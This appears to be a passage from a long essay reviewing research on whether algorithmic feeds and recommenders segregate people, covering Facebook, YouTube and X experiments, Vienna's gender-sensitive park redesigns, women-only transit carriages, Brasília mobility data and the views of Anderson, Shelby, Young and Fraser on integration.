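The internet researcher Zuckerman (2010), in *the partisan internet and the wider world*, objected to the online figure too. AOL News and Yahoo News had enormous mixed audiences partly because internet providers set them as the default homepage. Without those two sites, the index rises to 11.3, above that of national newspapers. Zuckerman's number is probably better for measuring what people choose for themselves. His objection also suggests that a default shown to everybody can mix social groups considerably, much as the restaurant chain Applebee's does.

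Gentzkow and Shapiro measured which sites people visited in 2009, when two readers of the same site mostly saw the same front page. Their study therefore doesn't test personalization directly.

Brown, Ventura and colleagues (2025), in *The relationship between offline partisan geographical segregation and online partisan segregation*, made a similar comparison for social media. They matched about 950,000 Twitter accounts to American voter records. For each person, they calculated the share of the 1,000 nearest voters who supported the same party and the share of followed accounts that leaned the same way. For the median Democrat, 71% of neighbors and 66% of followed accounts were on the same side. For the median Republican, the figures were 57% and 51%. Republicans over 60 were the exception, with a larger like-minded share among the accounts they followed than among their neighbors.

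The online figures measure whom people chose to follow, before any algorithm ranked the posts. Those choices seem to have produced a feed slightly more mixed than their neighborhood. However, a share of neighbors and a share of followed accounts may not be equivalent, because someone might read a followed account's posts every day and never speak to most of the thousand voters nearby.

### Fewer like-minded posts on Facebook

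The largest test of a feed's effects took place during the 2020 American election. Meta, which owns Facebook, worked with academics who had the final say over the analysis, and it could not block their results. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, first measured what American adults saw. For the median user, 50.4% of posts came from friends, pages and groups that shared their political leaning and 14.7% from sources that leaned the other way. The rest came from sources in between.

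About a fifth of Facebook users in the United States got more than three-quarters of their posts from like-minded sources. Facebook had 231 million monthly users there, so a fifth is tens of millions of people. Posts about politics made up only 6.9% of what the median user saw.

The experiment randomly assigned half of its 23,377 Facebook participants to see less from like-minded sources for three months. Facebook ranked all posts from those sources lower in the feed, including posts about pets or holidays, because a friend's ordinary posts can also signal political identity. Posts from like-minded sources made up 36.2% of what these users saw, compared with 53.7% in the comparison group. On a typical day, they saw 92 such posts instead of 143.

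The share of posts from sources that leaned the other way rose from 20.7% to 27.9%, roughly 16 more posts a day, and the share from sources in between rose by more. The users also saw slightly less uncivil language.

The researchers found no measurable effect on any of the eight main attitude measures they had named in advance, which included affective polarization, extremity of views and belief in false claims. They could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more. An effect of 0.08, which Lowe found for arranged contact, is still possible, but it looks unlikely for the seven measures whose estimates were within 0.03 of zero.

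This is strong evidence that a moderate change in the mix of a feed does little in three months. It is weaker evidence about the effects of years of use, since the participants had already spent a long time on Facebook. Adding like-minded posts might also harden attitudes more than removing them softens attitudes. The researchers chose to remove them for ethical reasons, but critics of personalization worry about adding them.

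The experiment also gives evidence about people's own choices. Users who saw fewer like-minded posts were more likely to click on, like or share the ones that remained, and less likely to respond to each post from the other side. A ranking system that learns from these responses would tend to restore the old mix.

### Slanted recommendations on a copy of YouTube

*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes four experiments with 8,883 Americans on a website that looked like YouTube but let the researchers control the recommendations. In three of the experiments, participants watched a video about gun control or the minimum wage, then chose each next video from four real YouTube recommendations, watching up to five in total. A random half got balanced lists, with two videos on each side of the issue.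 The others got slanted lists, with three videos on the same side as the one they had just watched and one on the other.

The slanted list raised the share of liberal videos watched among liberals by 6 percentage points and lowered it among conservatives by 12. Random clicking would have changed the share by about 12 points. Whichever list they had, participants also chose videos from their own side 4 to 5 points more often than they would have by clicking at random. So on this site the software shifted viewing at least as much as people's tastes did, though Liu and colleagues had deliberately made the list more slanted than YouTube's.

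Opinions barely changed after an average of 23 minutes of viewing, and most estimates were indistinguishable from zero. The exceptions were small and came from one experiment, in which the slanted list moved conservatives by 0.03 on a policy scale from 0 to 1, and moderates who had started with a conservative video by 0.05. The first video had a measurable effect on moderates who then got the slanted list, so the experiment could detect persuasion.

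The fourth experiment instead tested the "rabbit hole" idea that recommendations become steadily more extreme. Participants watched either a sequence of increasingly extreme videos about the minimum wage or one that stayed at the same level, and the two groups ended up with the same opinions. When Liu and colleagues examined real recommendations, the videos suggested after an extreme one were slightly more moderate.

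Half an hour is short, and the researchers say they can't rule out effects of months of viewing or effects on a small, susceptible group. A more important limitation here is that their recommendations did not draw on anyone's viewing history, so the experiment tested slanted lists, which are one possible result of personalization. Other researchers have used automated accounts to study the effect of viewing history. Haroon and colleagues used 100,000 of them and argued that YouTube directed right-wing accounts toward extreme material. Hosseinmardi and colleagues found that when an account with an extremist history began watching moderate videos, its recommendations soon moved away from that history.

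Studies of other platforms reached similar conclusions about how much the software contributes. Liu and colleagues, summarizing the 2020 Facebook research, report that algorithmic personalization explained some, but less than half, of the like-minded content people saw. In 2023, Robertson and colleagues found that people engaged with more partisan news than Google Search had shown them.

### Hostile posts on X

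The Facebook experiment changed which side posts came from. An experiment on X, formerly Twitter, changed how hostile they were, and attitudes did move.

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) reordered participants' feeds without the platform's help. Participants installed a browser extension that intercepted their feed and sent it to a server, where a large language model scored each political post on eight features, such as hostility toward the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. A post with at least four of the features counted as hostile. The server then reordered the posts and returned them, adding about three seconds to the first page load.

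The researchers ran two parallel trials in the summer of 2024, with 1,256 people in total. In one, the extension moved hostile posts far down the feed, and people saw 91% fewer of them than the comparison group. In the other, it added about 11 hostile posts a day that matched the participant's own politics. Participants used their normal feeds for three days, then the changed feeds for a week.

Participants rated their feelings about the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer than the comparison group, and those who saw more ended up 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues equate changes of this size with about three years of the long-term rise in hostility between American parties. Most participants noticed no difference in their feeds, so they probably weren't just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

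The equivalence makes the effect sound larger than it is. The effect was only two degrees out of a hundred, its range of uncertainty almost reached zero in both trials, and nobody knows how long it lasted. Effects on anger and sadness appeared while people were scrolling but not in the survey afterward. Only people with fairly political feeds could take part. Still, a week of seeing less hostility did more to improve feelings about the other party than three months of seeing fewer like-minded sources.

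The posts that the researchers added were attacks on opponents by people on the participant's own side. This suggests that a feed can worsen attitudes toward a group without showing posts by its members, and that counting how often people see the other side misses part of the problem.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) studied X's real algorithm instead of a modified one. In 2023, X let users choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological feed of posts from accounts they followed. The researchers randomly assigned 4,965 active American users to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. About a quarter had been using the chronological feed beforehand, so the experiment could test the effects of switching the algorithm on and of switching it off.

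People who switched the algorithm on became somewhat more conservative, with an overall shift in political opinions of 0.12 standard deviations. They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans stressed, such as immigration and crime, and 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president. People who switched the algorithm off did not shift back. Switching in either direction had no effect on affective polarization.

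Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts users followed while the algorithm was on. It showed them posts by conservative activists, and some users began to follow those accounts, which then also appeared in their chronological feeds. The chronological feeds of people who had spent the seven weeks on the algorithm contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. Someone who turns the algorithm off therefore still sees much of the content it led them to.

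This may explain why an earlier experiment on Facebook and Instagram found no effect on attitudes. In 2020, as part of the same project as Nyhan and colleagues' work, researchers replaced the algorithmic feed with a chronological one. People saw different political content and used the platforms less, but most would have built their lists of friends and pages under the algorithm. However, the people who had chosen the chronological feed on X may also differ from other users in ways that made them easier to influence, and the X study could only partly check this.

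The X results fit the filter bubble hypothesis badly in one respect, because the algorithm increased the amount of conservative material shown to people of both parties. Conservative posts made up 9.3% of the political posts that Democrats saw in the algorithmic feed and 5.4% in the chronological one, so the algorithm slightly widened their exposure. Only posts by political activists followed the expected pattern, with the algorithm favoring activists from the user's own side. The change in opinion seems to have come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly moved, but the sample was too small to be sure of that difference.

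These experiments all concern ranked lists of posts or videos, and their results may not apply to personalized chatbots. A chatbot usually gives one answer where a feed shows dozens of items, so users have less chance to notice or choose an opposing view.

### Conversations across group lines online

Feeds mostly let people watch each other, but the internet also lets people from different groups talk. Experiments on these online conversations have had better results than experiments on meeting in person. Lowe found an advantage of about 0.25 standard deviations for online contact, which held up when he accounted for how long the contact lasted and how soon researchers measured its effect.

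Six of the seven online experiments in his review matched supporters of rival political parties, and six used only text messages. In a typical one, Rossiter and Carlson had some Americans chat online about the 2020 election with a supporter of the other party, while others wrote an essay on the same topic. Three days later, those who had chatted were 0.36 standard deviations less hostile toward the other party.

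Lowe offers three explanations. Typing to a stranger may cause less anxiety than meeting one in person, so the conversation goes better. Online experiments may also be easier to run carefully, and participants may pay more attention to the task and the survey. Or the setting may be so artificial that participants guess what the researchers hope to find and answer accordingly. Only the first explanation would mean that online contact itself works better.

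Differences between the groups studied probably also explain part of the online advantage. None of the in-person experiments dealt with political parties; they were about ethnicity, religion, refugees and other divisions. Feelings about a rival party may be easier to soften than feelings about a religious group with which one's own has a violent history. The seventh online study, which was about religion, also found a strong positive effect, but it is only one study. Lowe suggests randomly assigning people to meet online or in person, which would be a much better test than comparing separate experiments.

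These conversations also have little in common with scrolling, because researchers chose the partner and the topic, and each person had someone replying to them. *Can intergroup contact on social media improve intergroup relations?* (2025) tested something closer to ordinary use in three studies with 646 participants. People who had more contact with other racial groups on social media were less prejudiced and behaved better toward those groups, both when the researchers compared people with one another and when they followed them over time. But when the researchers changed the racial mix of the accounts posting in participants' real Twitter feeds, they found no effect on attitudes or behavior.

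With so few participants, the experiment could have missed a small effect. But a similar pattern appears in ordinary offline contact, where tolerant people also have more contact and adding contact has little measurable effect. Of the feed experiments, this one bears most directly on tolerance between ethnic groups because it varied race and measured prejudice.

### What carries over to places

The feed findings on attitudes are the hardest to apply to physical spaces. In a feed, people encounter members of other groups mostly through their opinions, and the posts that get the most attention are often the angriest. In a supermarket queue, people can usually see a stranger's age and perhaps guess their ethnicity or religion, but they rarely learn how the stranger votes, and they may talk only about the weather. It is also harder to get away from a fellow bus passenger than to scroll past a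 post. So the feed experiments can't show that losing brief everyday exchanges would be harmless, and Piccardi and colleagues' result doesn't prove that a less hostile street would make people more tolerant.

The interaction between software and habits probably transfers better to physical places. Following an account on X resembles becoming a regular at a café. If an app leads someone to a handful of places and they keep going back, switching off personalization later may change little, because the habit no longer depends on the app. In that case, European users' right to recommendations without profiling would help people who use it from the start more than those who opt out after five years. Researchers should also measure what happens when people start using a recommender, since an experiment that only removes one could miss the effect, as the early Facebook experiments may have.

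Physical places also have limited capacity, unlike posts in a feed. A feed that ranks posts identically for everyone can show a whole country the same post, but if everyone gets the same ranking of restaurants, the top ones fill up and most people have to choose one further down the list.

The more important difference is that moving one person changes whom other people meet. Suppose a café has ten Green and ten Blue customers, so about 53% of the people around each Green are Blue. If an app persuades five Blues to go elsewhere and five more Greens take their seats, that share falls to 26% for each of the original ten Greens, even though none of them uses the app. If the app had changed five people's feeds instead, the ten Greens' feeds would be almost unchanged.

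This makes experiments on places harder to run. Nyhan and colleagues could assign individual Facebook users at random because one user's feed had little effect on another's. In the café, the Greens without the app would be the natural comparison group, but the app has changed their surroundings too. Comparing users with non-users would show little difference, and researchers could wrongly conclude that the app had no effect. They would have to assign whole towns or districts that exchange few visitors at random, which requires far more people and money.

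Distance limits how far software can separate people in physical places. A feed can gather like-minded users from a whole country, but a restaurant app can only fill a room with people who live or work within reach. Brown and colleagues found the clearest sign of this among Republicans in the most densely populated areas and Democrats in the most sparsely populated ones, who had more like-minded company on Twitter than among their neighbors. In a town with ten Blues, no ranking of venues can surround a Blue with a crowd of other Blues every evening, but a feed can do so in minutes. Places therefore stay more mixed than feeds for members of a local minority, whether or not they want a place of their own.

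## When tailored or separate spaces do good

In 2000, a workshop gave eight girls who spent time beside Vienna's Danube Canal measuring tapes, boards and plastic sheeting to lay out a stretch of the bank at full size. According to Stadt Wien's *Geschlechtssensible Freiraumgestaltung*, the city government's account of its work on parks, they asked for a retreat that only girls could use, a space for sport that boys didn't dominate, and a spot for talking to one another and meeting other people, including boys. The girls wanted both separate space and contact with others on the same stretch of bank, whereas people who worry about personalization often assume that the first comes at the expense of the second.

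Someone who stays away from a shared place meets nobody there. If tailoring the place brings that person in, it increases co-presence.

### The parks girls had left

In a study for the city in 1996 and 1997, the social scientists Edit Schlaffer and Cheryl Benard found that girls almost entirely stopped using Vienna's parks and playgrounds between the ages of 10 and 13. Space was scarce, and the most assertive groups took it. A Vienna text reposted as SDRPC's *From Vienna* reports that 70% of girls and 44% of boys thought it unwise to try to share a space that older boys already occupied. Among those who tried, 82% of girls and 47% of boys were refused. If everyone who thought it unwise stayed out and everyone else tried, about 5 in 100 girls and 30 in 100 boys would get in. SUTD's *Reclaiming Public Space for Teenage Girls* (2026) quotes a 14-year-old in British research who asked, "Why would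 I go to the park? There's nothing there for me."

By spring 2001 Vienna had rebuilt two parks, according to Stadt Wien's *Wettbewerb geschlechtssensible Parkgestaltung*. In both, the designers removed the football cage, a fenced court that boys controlled. In Einsiedlerpark they built several smaller courts that different groups could use at once, with wide entrances and seats inside the fence. They made the edges broad because they had noticed that girls tend to take over a space gradually from its edges. In Bruno-Kreisky-Park they replaced the cage with open meadow and expected the older boys to move to new ball courts next door.

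The city wanted a balanced mix of girls and boys. Prvulović (2008), in *Möglichkeiten der Einflussnahme von in der offenen Kinder- und Jugendarbeit tätigen Vereinen*, a paper from a youth-work course, notes that planners did not want girls' parks, which might have reinforced the usual gender roles.

Researchers compared who came to the two parks, what they did and how the groups interacted before and after the work. That is a good way to test the redesign, but Stadt Wien describes the method without giving results. Eva Kail, a planner who pioneered the approach, says in Seenthis' *How Vienna built a gender equal city* that more girls used the parks afterward and took up more of the space. Behavioral Scientist's *How Better Urban Planning Can Improve Gender Equality* also reports an increase, but gives no figures. Stadt Wien's *Rudolf-Bednar-Park* (2013) evaluates a newer park using nine three-hour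 observation sessions and interviews with 69 people. That park opened in 2008 in a new district, so the evaluators had no earlier version to compare it with.

*Eingeschlossen* (Kaiser, 2026), a diploma thesis on Vienna's ball cages, concludes from observations and four expert interviews that girls still disappear from public space at about the age of ten. This can be true even if the pilot parks worked, because the city planned at least one redesigned park in each of its 23 districts (Urban Sustainability Exchange, *Gender-sensitive park design at Einsiedlerpark and St. Johann Park*), which would leave many others unchanged. The redesigns probably brought in some girls, but the published evidence doesn't show how many.

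Behavioral Scientist also objects that the new courts and secluded corners made boys and girls less likely to interact and left the boys' dominance intact. Suppose a park has 40 boys and 10 girls, and the redesign brings in 20 more girls. For each boy, the share of girls among the other people in the park rises from about 20% to 43%. If the new girls stay in their own corner, the two sexes may talk no more than before. But the new girls weren't talking to the boys when they stayed at home either, so the objection holds mainly for the ten girls who were already there.

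Stadt Wien argues that girls also need park staff who run activities and enforce rules for sharing, because design alone is not enough.

### Access, signs and translation

A printed sign is already tailored to people who can see it and read its language, and screens that adapt to each viewer can make the same information available to others.

Recommendations can do something similar for people with limited mobility. Since 2020, Google Maps has had a setting that makes information about wheelchair access more prominent. Suppose 15 of a town's 50 restaurants have step-free entrances. A general top-ten list that ignores steps will include about three restaurants that a wheelchair user can enter, while a filtered list can include ten. Most other customers in those restaurants don't use wheelchairs, so the filter helps wheelchair users mix with people who don't. A filter on price or past visits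 is more likely to surround people with others like themselves.

One drawback of the filter is that it hides the problem from owners. If a restaurant has a step at the door, the app sends customers elsewhere, and the owner never sees them or hears a complaint. The filter also works only where somebody has recorded whether there is a step.

Live translation could increase contact more directly, since two people sitting on the same bench can't say much to each other without a common language. The best evidence that machine translation helps strangers deal with one another comes from trade. Erik Brynjolfsson, Xiang Hui and Meng Liu found in *Does Machine Translation Affect International Trade?* (2019) that exports on eBay rose by about 11% when the company introduced a better translation system.

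Buying a camera from a stranger abroad is very different from chatting at a bus stop, and there seems to be no good experiment on whether translating earphones make strangers talk more. The earphones can't make people want to talk. Many passengers in Enos's experiment near Boston probably couldn't understand the Spanish speakers, but an earphone would have made little difference unless someone had wanted to start a conversation. Translation may also lead some newcomers to put off learning the local language, which they would need for closer relationships. It is still the clearest case of a personal device that could increase contact between groups, and researchers could test it cheaply by pairing strangers who share no language.

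### Women-only carriages

Some people stay away from shared places because of how others treat them there. Mexico City reserves some subway cars for women at certain hours. Arturo Aguilar, Emilio Gutiérrez and Paula Soto compared passengers' experiences with and without the rule in *Benefits and Unintended Consequences of Gender Segregation in Public Transportation* (2021). With the rule in force, sexual harassment of women fell by 2.9 percentage points, but other aggression among men, such as shoving and insults, rose by 15.3 points. The researchers do not conclude that the rule did more harm than good, since being groped and being shoved are very different harms.

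In Rio de Janeiro, Florence Kondylis and colleagues randomly varied what women gained or lost by riding in a carriage reserved for them, and collected reports on 22,000 rides (*Demand for Safe Spaces*, 2020). Assigning women to the reserved carriage halved physical harassment, and about a fifth of the women were willing to give up 20% of the fare to ride there. But tests of automatic associations suggested that people thought less of women who rode in the mixed carriages, and the researchers warn that this stigma might outweigh the benefit. Once a protected option exists, others may assume that a woman who doesn't use it has accepted the risk.

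The carriages matter for mixing because fear affects where people go. Girija Borker found that women at Delhi University would choose a considerably worse college to travel by a safer route. If a reserved carriage gets a student to the better college, she spends half an hour less among male strangers but years in classes with students she would otherwise not have met. The carriage studies did not follow women to their destinations, so the size of this gain is a guess.

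URBACT's *Gender Equal Cities* reports a similar effect at Swedish sports facilities, where women-only hours led more women and girls to come at all hours. Separation at first may help bring beginners into a place that they later share with others.

### Separate publics

In *Rethinking the Public Sphere* (1990), the philosopher Nancy Fraser made a related argument about speech. She rejected the idea that people can debate as equals by agreeing to ignore differences in status, because those with more status still interrupt more and their way of speaking is treated as neutral. She argued that subordinated groups therefore need settings of their own, which she called subaltern counterpublics, where they can work out what is wrong and find words for it. Her main example was American feminism, with its bookstores, journals, conferences and meeting places. Women there developed terms such as "sexual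 harassment" and "date rape", then used them to persuade people outside the movement.

Fraser valued counterpublics both as places to regroup and as bases for addressing the wider public, though she acknowledged that some are undemocratic. Software that helped scattered people with a shared problem find a meeting place would suit her argument well, but software that only steered them toward places they would probably like wouldn't put them in contact with people they need to persuade.

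Protection also depends on who knows about the separation. Vienna has a supervised garden for girls that outsiders can't see into, but if an app infers that a man is gay and puts gay bars at the top of his list, anyone looking over his shoulder may learn something he had kept private.

### Who travels to mix

Proposals for more mixing rarely specify who should travel. In *Planning for isolation?*, Renninger (2026) studied a month of phone records from 331,934 people in Brasília, divided into fifths by estimated income. People counted as sharing a place if they were in the same small area, roughly a building and its plot, during the same half hour. The poorest fifth traveled 2.87 times as far as the richest to reach mixed-class encounters.

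The gap is far smaller for travel in general. The typical range of a person's movements was 4.18 km in the poorest fifth and 3.98 km in the richest. The poor had to go much farther specifically to be among other classes, because homes are spread widely while jobs and amenities cluster in a few centers. The areas with the most mixing made up just over 4% of the city's plots. When the richest fifth went out, on average 52% of the people around them came from their own fifth and 9% from the poorest.

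Those centers became more segregated at weekends, when fewer people commuted. Much of Brasília's mixing therefore probably consists of poorer people working near richer ones, often without the equal status that Allport thought important. The 2.87 figure describes people's journeys, not the quality of any contact that followed.

In *Urban mobility enables deprivation bubble breaking in Indian and Mexican cities*, Liao, Delussu and colleagues (2026) found that in 78% of areas across 64 cities, residents' trips took them on average to less deprived places than their own. Residents of deprived areas did this more than population and travel times would predict. In Mexico, visiting less deprived places was associated with longer journeys. Residents of neighborhoods with a greater variety of shops and services could meet more of their needs locally.

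A new clinic and a decent market in a poor district would save people long bus rides, but could also reduce the time they spend among richer people. A planner who looked only at experienced segregation would count the clinic as a loss, along with an app that finds a poor family a good dentist nearby.

### When contact lowers demands for equality

Better feelings between groups can also lead the less powerful group to expect fairer treatment than it gets. In a laboratory experiment reported in *The Irony of Harmony* (2009), Tamar Saguy and colleagues randomly gave one of two groups control over how to divide credits between them. Some pairs of groups first talked about what they had in common, and others about their differences. After talking about common ground, members of the powerless group liked the other group more, paid less attention to the inequality and expected a fair share. But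 the powerful group still favored itself, about as much as it did after conversations about differences.

Saguy's team also surveyed Arab citizens of Israel. Those with more Jewish friends had warmer attitudes toward Jews and saw them as fairer, but were less supportive of social change.

*A large-scale test of the link between intergroup contact and support for social change* (Hässler and colleagues, 2020) is the largest test, with 12,997 people in 69 countries. Among ethnic majorities and among heterosexual people who are not transgender, more contact was associated with more support for equality. Among ethnic, sexual and gender minorities, more contact was generally associated with less support. These associations varied a lot depending on how the researchers measured contact and support. In both the majority and minority groups, people with more contact were more willing to work in solidarity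 with the other group.

These are correlations, and minority members who are content with the status quo may simply have more majority friends. But the laboratory result makes the worry harder to dismiss. A good relationship between unequal groups requires more than low prejudice, and a program that made the poorer group more trusting while the richer group changed nothing would score well on most of the measures that contact researchers use.

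### Anderson, Shelby and Young

Philosophers, writing mostly about race in the United States, disagree about whether justice requires groups to mix. Elizabeth Anderson argues in *The Imperative of Integration* (2010) that it does, because segregation lets advantaged groups keep good schools, safe streets and job contacts for themselves. She adds that it damages democracy, because officials who live and work among their own group don't know what others need and don't have to answer to them. By integration she means taking part in shared institutions as equals, which is far more than passing in a square. The weak evidence on brief encounters therefore does little to weaken her case, but her case also gives limited support to people whose main concern is who eats in which restaurant.

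In *Dark Ghettos* (2016), Tommie Shelby objects to placing the burden of integration on the disadvantaged. Black Americans in poor neighborhoods are already victims of injustice. Policies that press them to move would have them leave friends, churches and familiar streets, and perhaps live beside hostile neighbors, partly to make other people less prejudiced. Shelby thinks justice requires an end to discrimination and a fair distribution of resources. If Black people still chose to live mostly near one another after that, they would be doing nothing wrong, and the state would have no reason to stop them.

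Anderson and Shelby disagree largely about a factual question, whether groups that live apart can stay equal. Anderson doubts it, because she thinks separation is how advantaged groups hoard opportunities. If she is right, resources sent to a separate neighborhood won't stay there. Shelby can reply that governments have never seriously tried to provide them. In Brasília, the poor travel because the jobs are elsewhere, which fits Anderson's account of separation. They also already do most of the work of integrating, which is Shelby's complaint.

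In *Justice and the Politics of Difference* (1990), Iris Marion Young described city life at its best as "the being together of strangers". People belong to different groups, some with their own streets, clubs and shops, and they meet in public places without having to become one community. In *Inclusion and Democracy* (2000), she argued that segregation is wrong because of exclusion and privilege, and that people may cluster with those they feel close to if the borders stay open and no cluster gets better services than another.

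### If mixing changed no attitudes

Even if sharing a square had no effect on prejudice, Young would still think that a city of sealed districts had lost something, because she valued the variety and surprise of city life as a way of living. Anderson would still worry about officials who know only people from their own group. Many people also feel that keeping a square open to everyone expresses equal standing. Barring members of one religion from a bench would be wrong even if it changed nobody's opinion of that religion.

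So the value of common public space does not depend entirely on measured tolerance. But the bench example supports a right to enter, and personalization rarely takes that away. Blues may still walk into the north square even if an app never suggests it to them. Critics who want people to actually be there together need a stronger claim that specifies who should go out of their way and how far. They then need measurements again, because it is hard to decide whether mixing justifies an extra hour on a bus without some idea of what it does for people.

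### Chosen and inferred separation

A woman who boards a reserved carriage can see from the sign that it is reserved, and she can take a different carriage tomorrow. When an app guesses her income and shows her a list of restaurants without indicating which ones it left out, she hasn't asked for the separation, may not know about it, and can't correct a wrong guess about who she is. Chen and colleagues' test of language models suggests that stating her budget might not help either.

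Past behavior is a poor substitute for asking people what they want, because a recommender can't tell from it why someone stopped going to a bar. Choice alone isn't a sufficient test of whether separation does good, since the rich choose it too. About 95% of the people in Brasília's lakefront suburbs belong to the richest fifth, though the city's planner, Lúcio Costa, insisted that the shore stay public. A person's choice can also affect others, as the stigma in Rio's mixed carriages shows.

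The philosophers would probably agree about more cases than their dispute suggests. Fraser and Shelby could accept a women's hour, a step-free filter or a guide to places where a minority language is spoken, because users ask for them and can turn them off. Anderson could accept these too, as long as they help people take part in common institutions, but she could not accept the same right to withdraw for people who are hoarding advantages. Young would look at how open the borders of such spaces are. The girls' stage on Vienna's Reumannplatz might satisfy all four. According to ÖGUT (2022), it came out of a long consultation and mainly serves girls, schools and social organizations, but is also meant to be for everyone.

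None of them has an obvious reason to defend a system that guesses a person's group and shows them less of their city without telling them, except perhaps where the guess protects someone from harm, and even then the company could ask first.

Anderson and Shelby would disagree about what an app should do by default for people who set no preference. On Anderson's view, a platform might have good reason to favor mixed places. Shelby would want to know whose trips got longer. In Brasília, a company could satisfy both by sending lakefront residents, who now travel least to meet people from other groups, to mixed centers in the satellite cities. But someone would first have to build more of those centers, as Renninger recommends.
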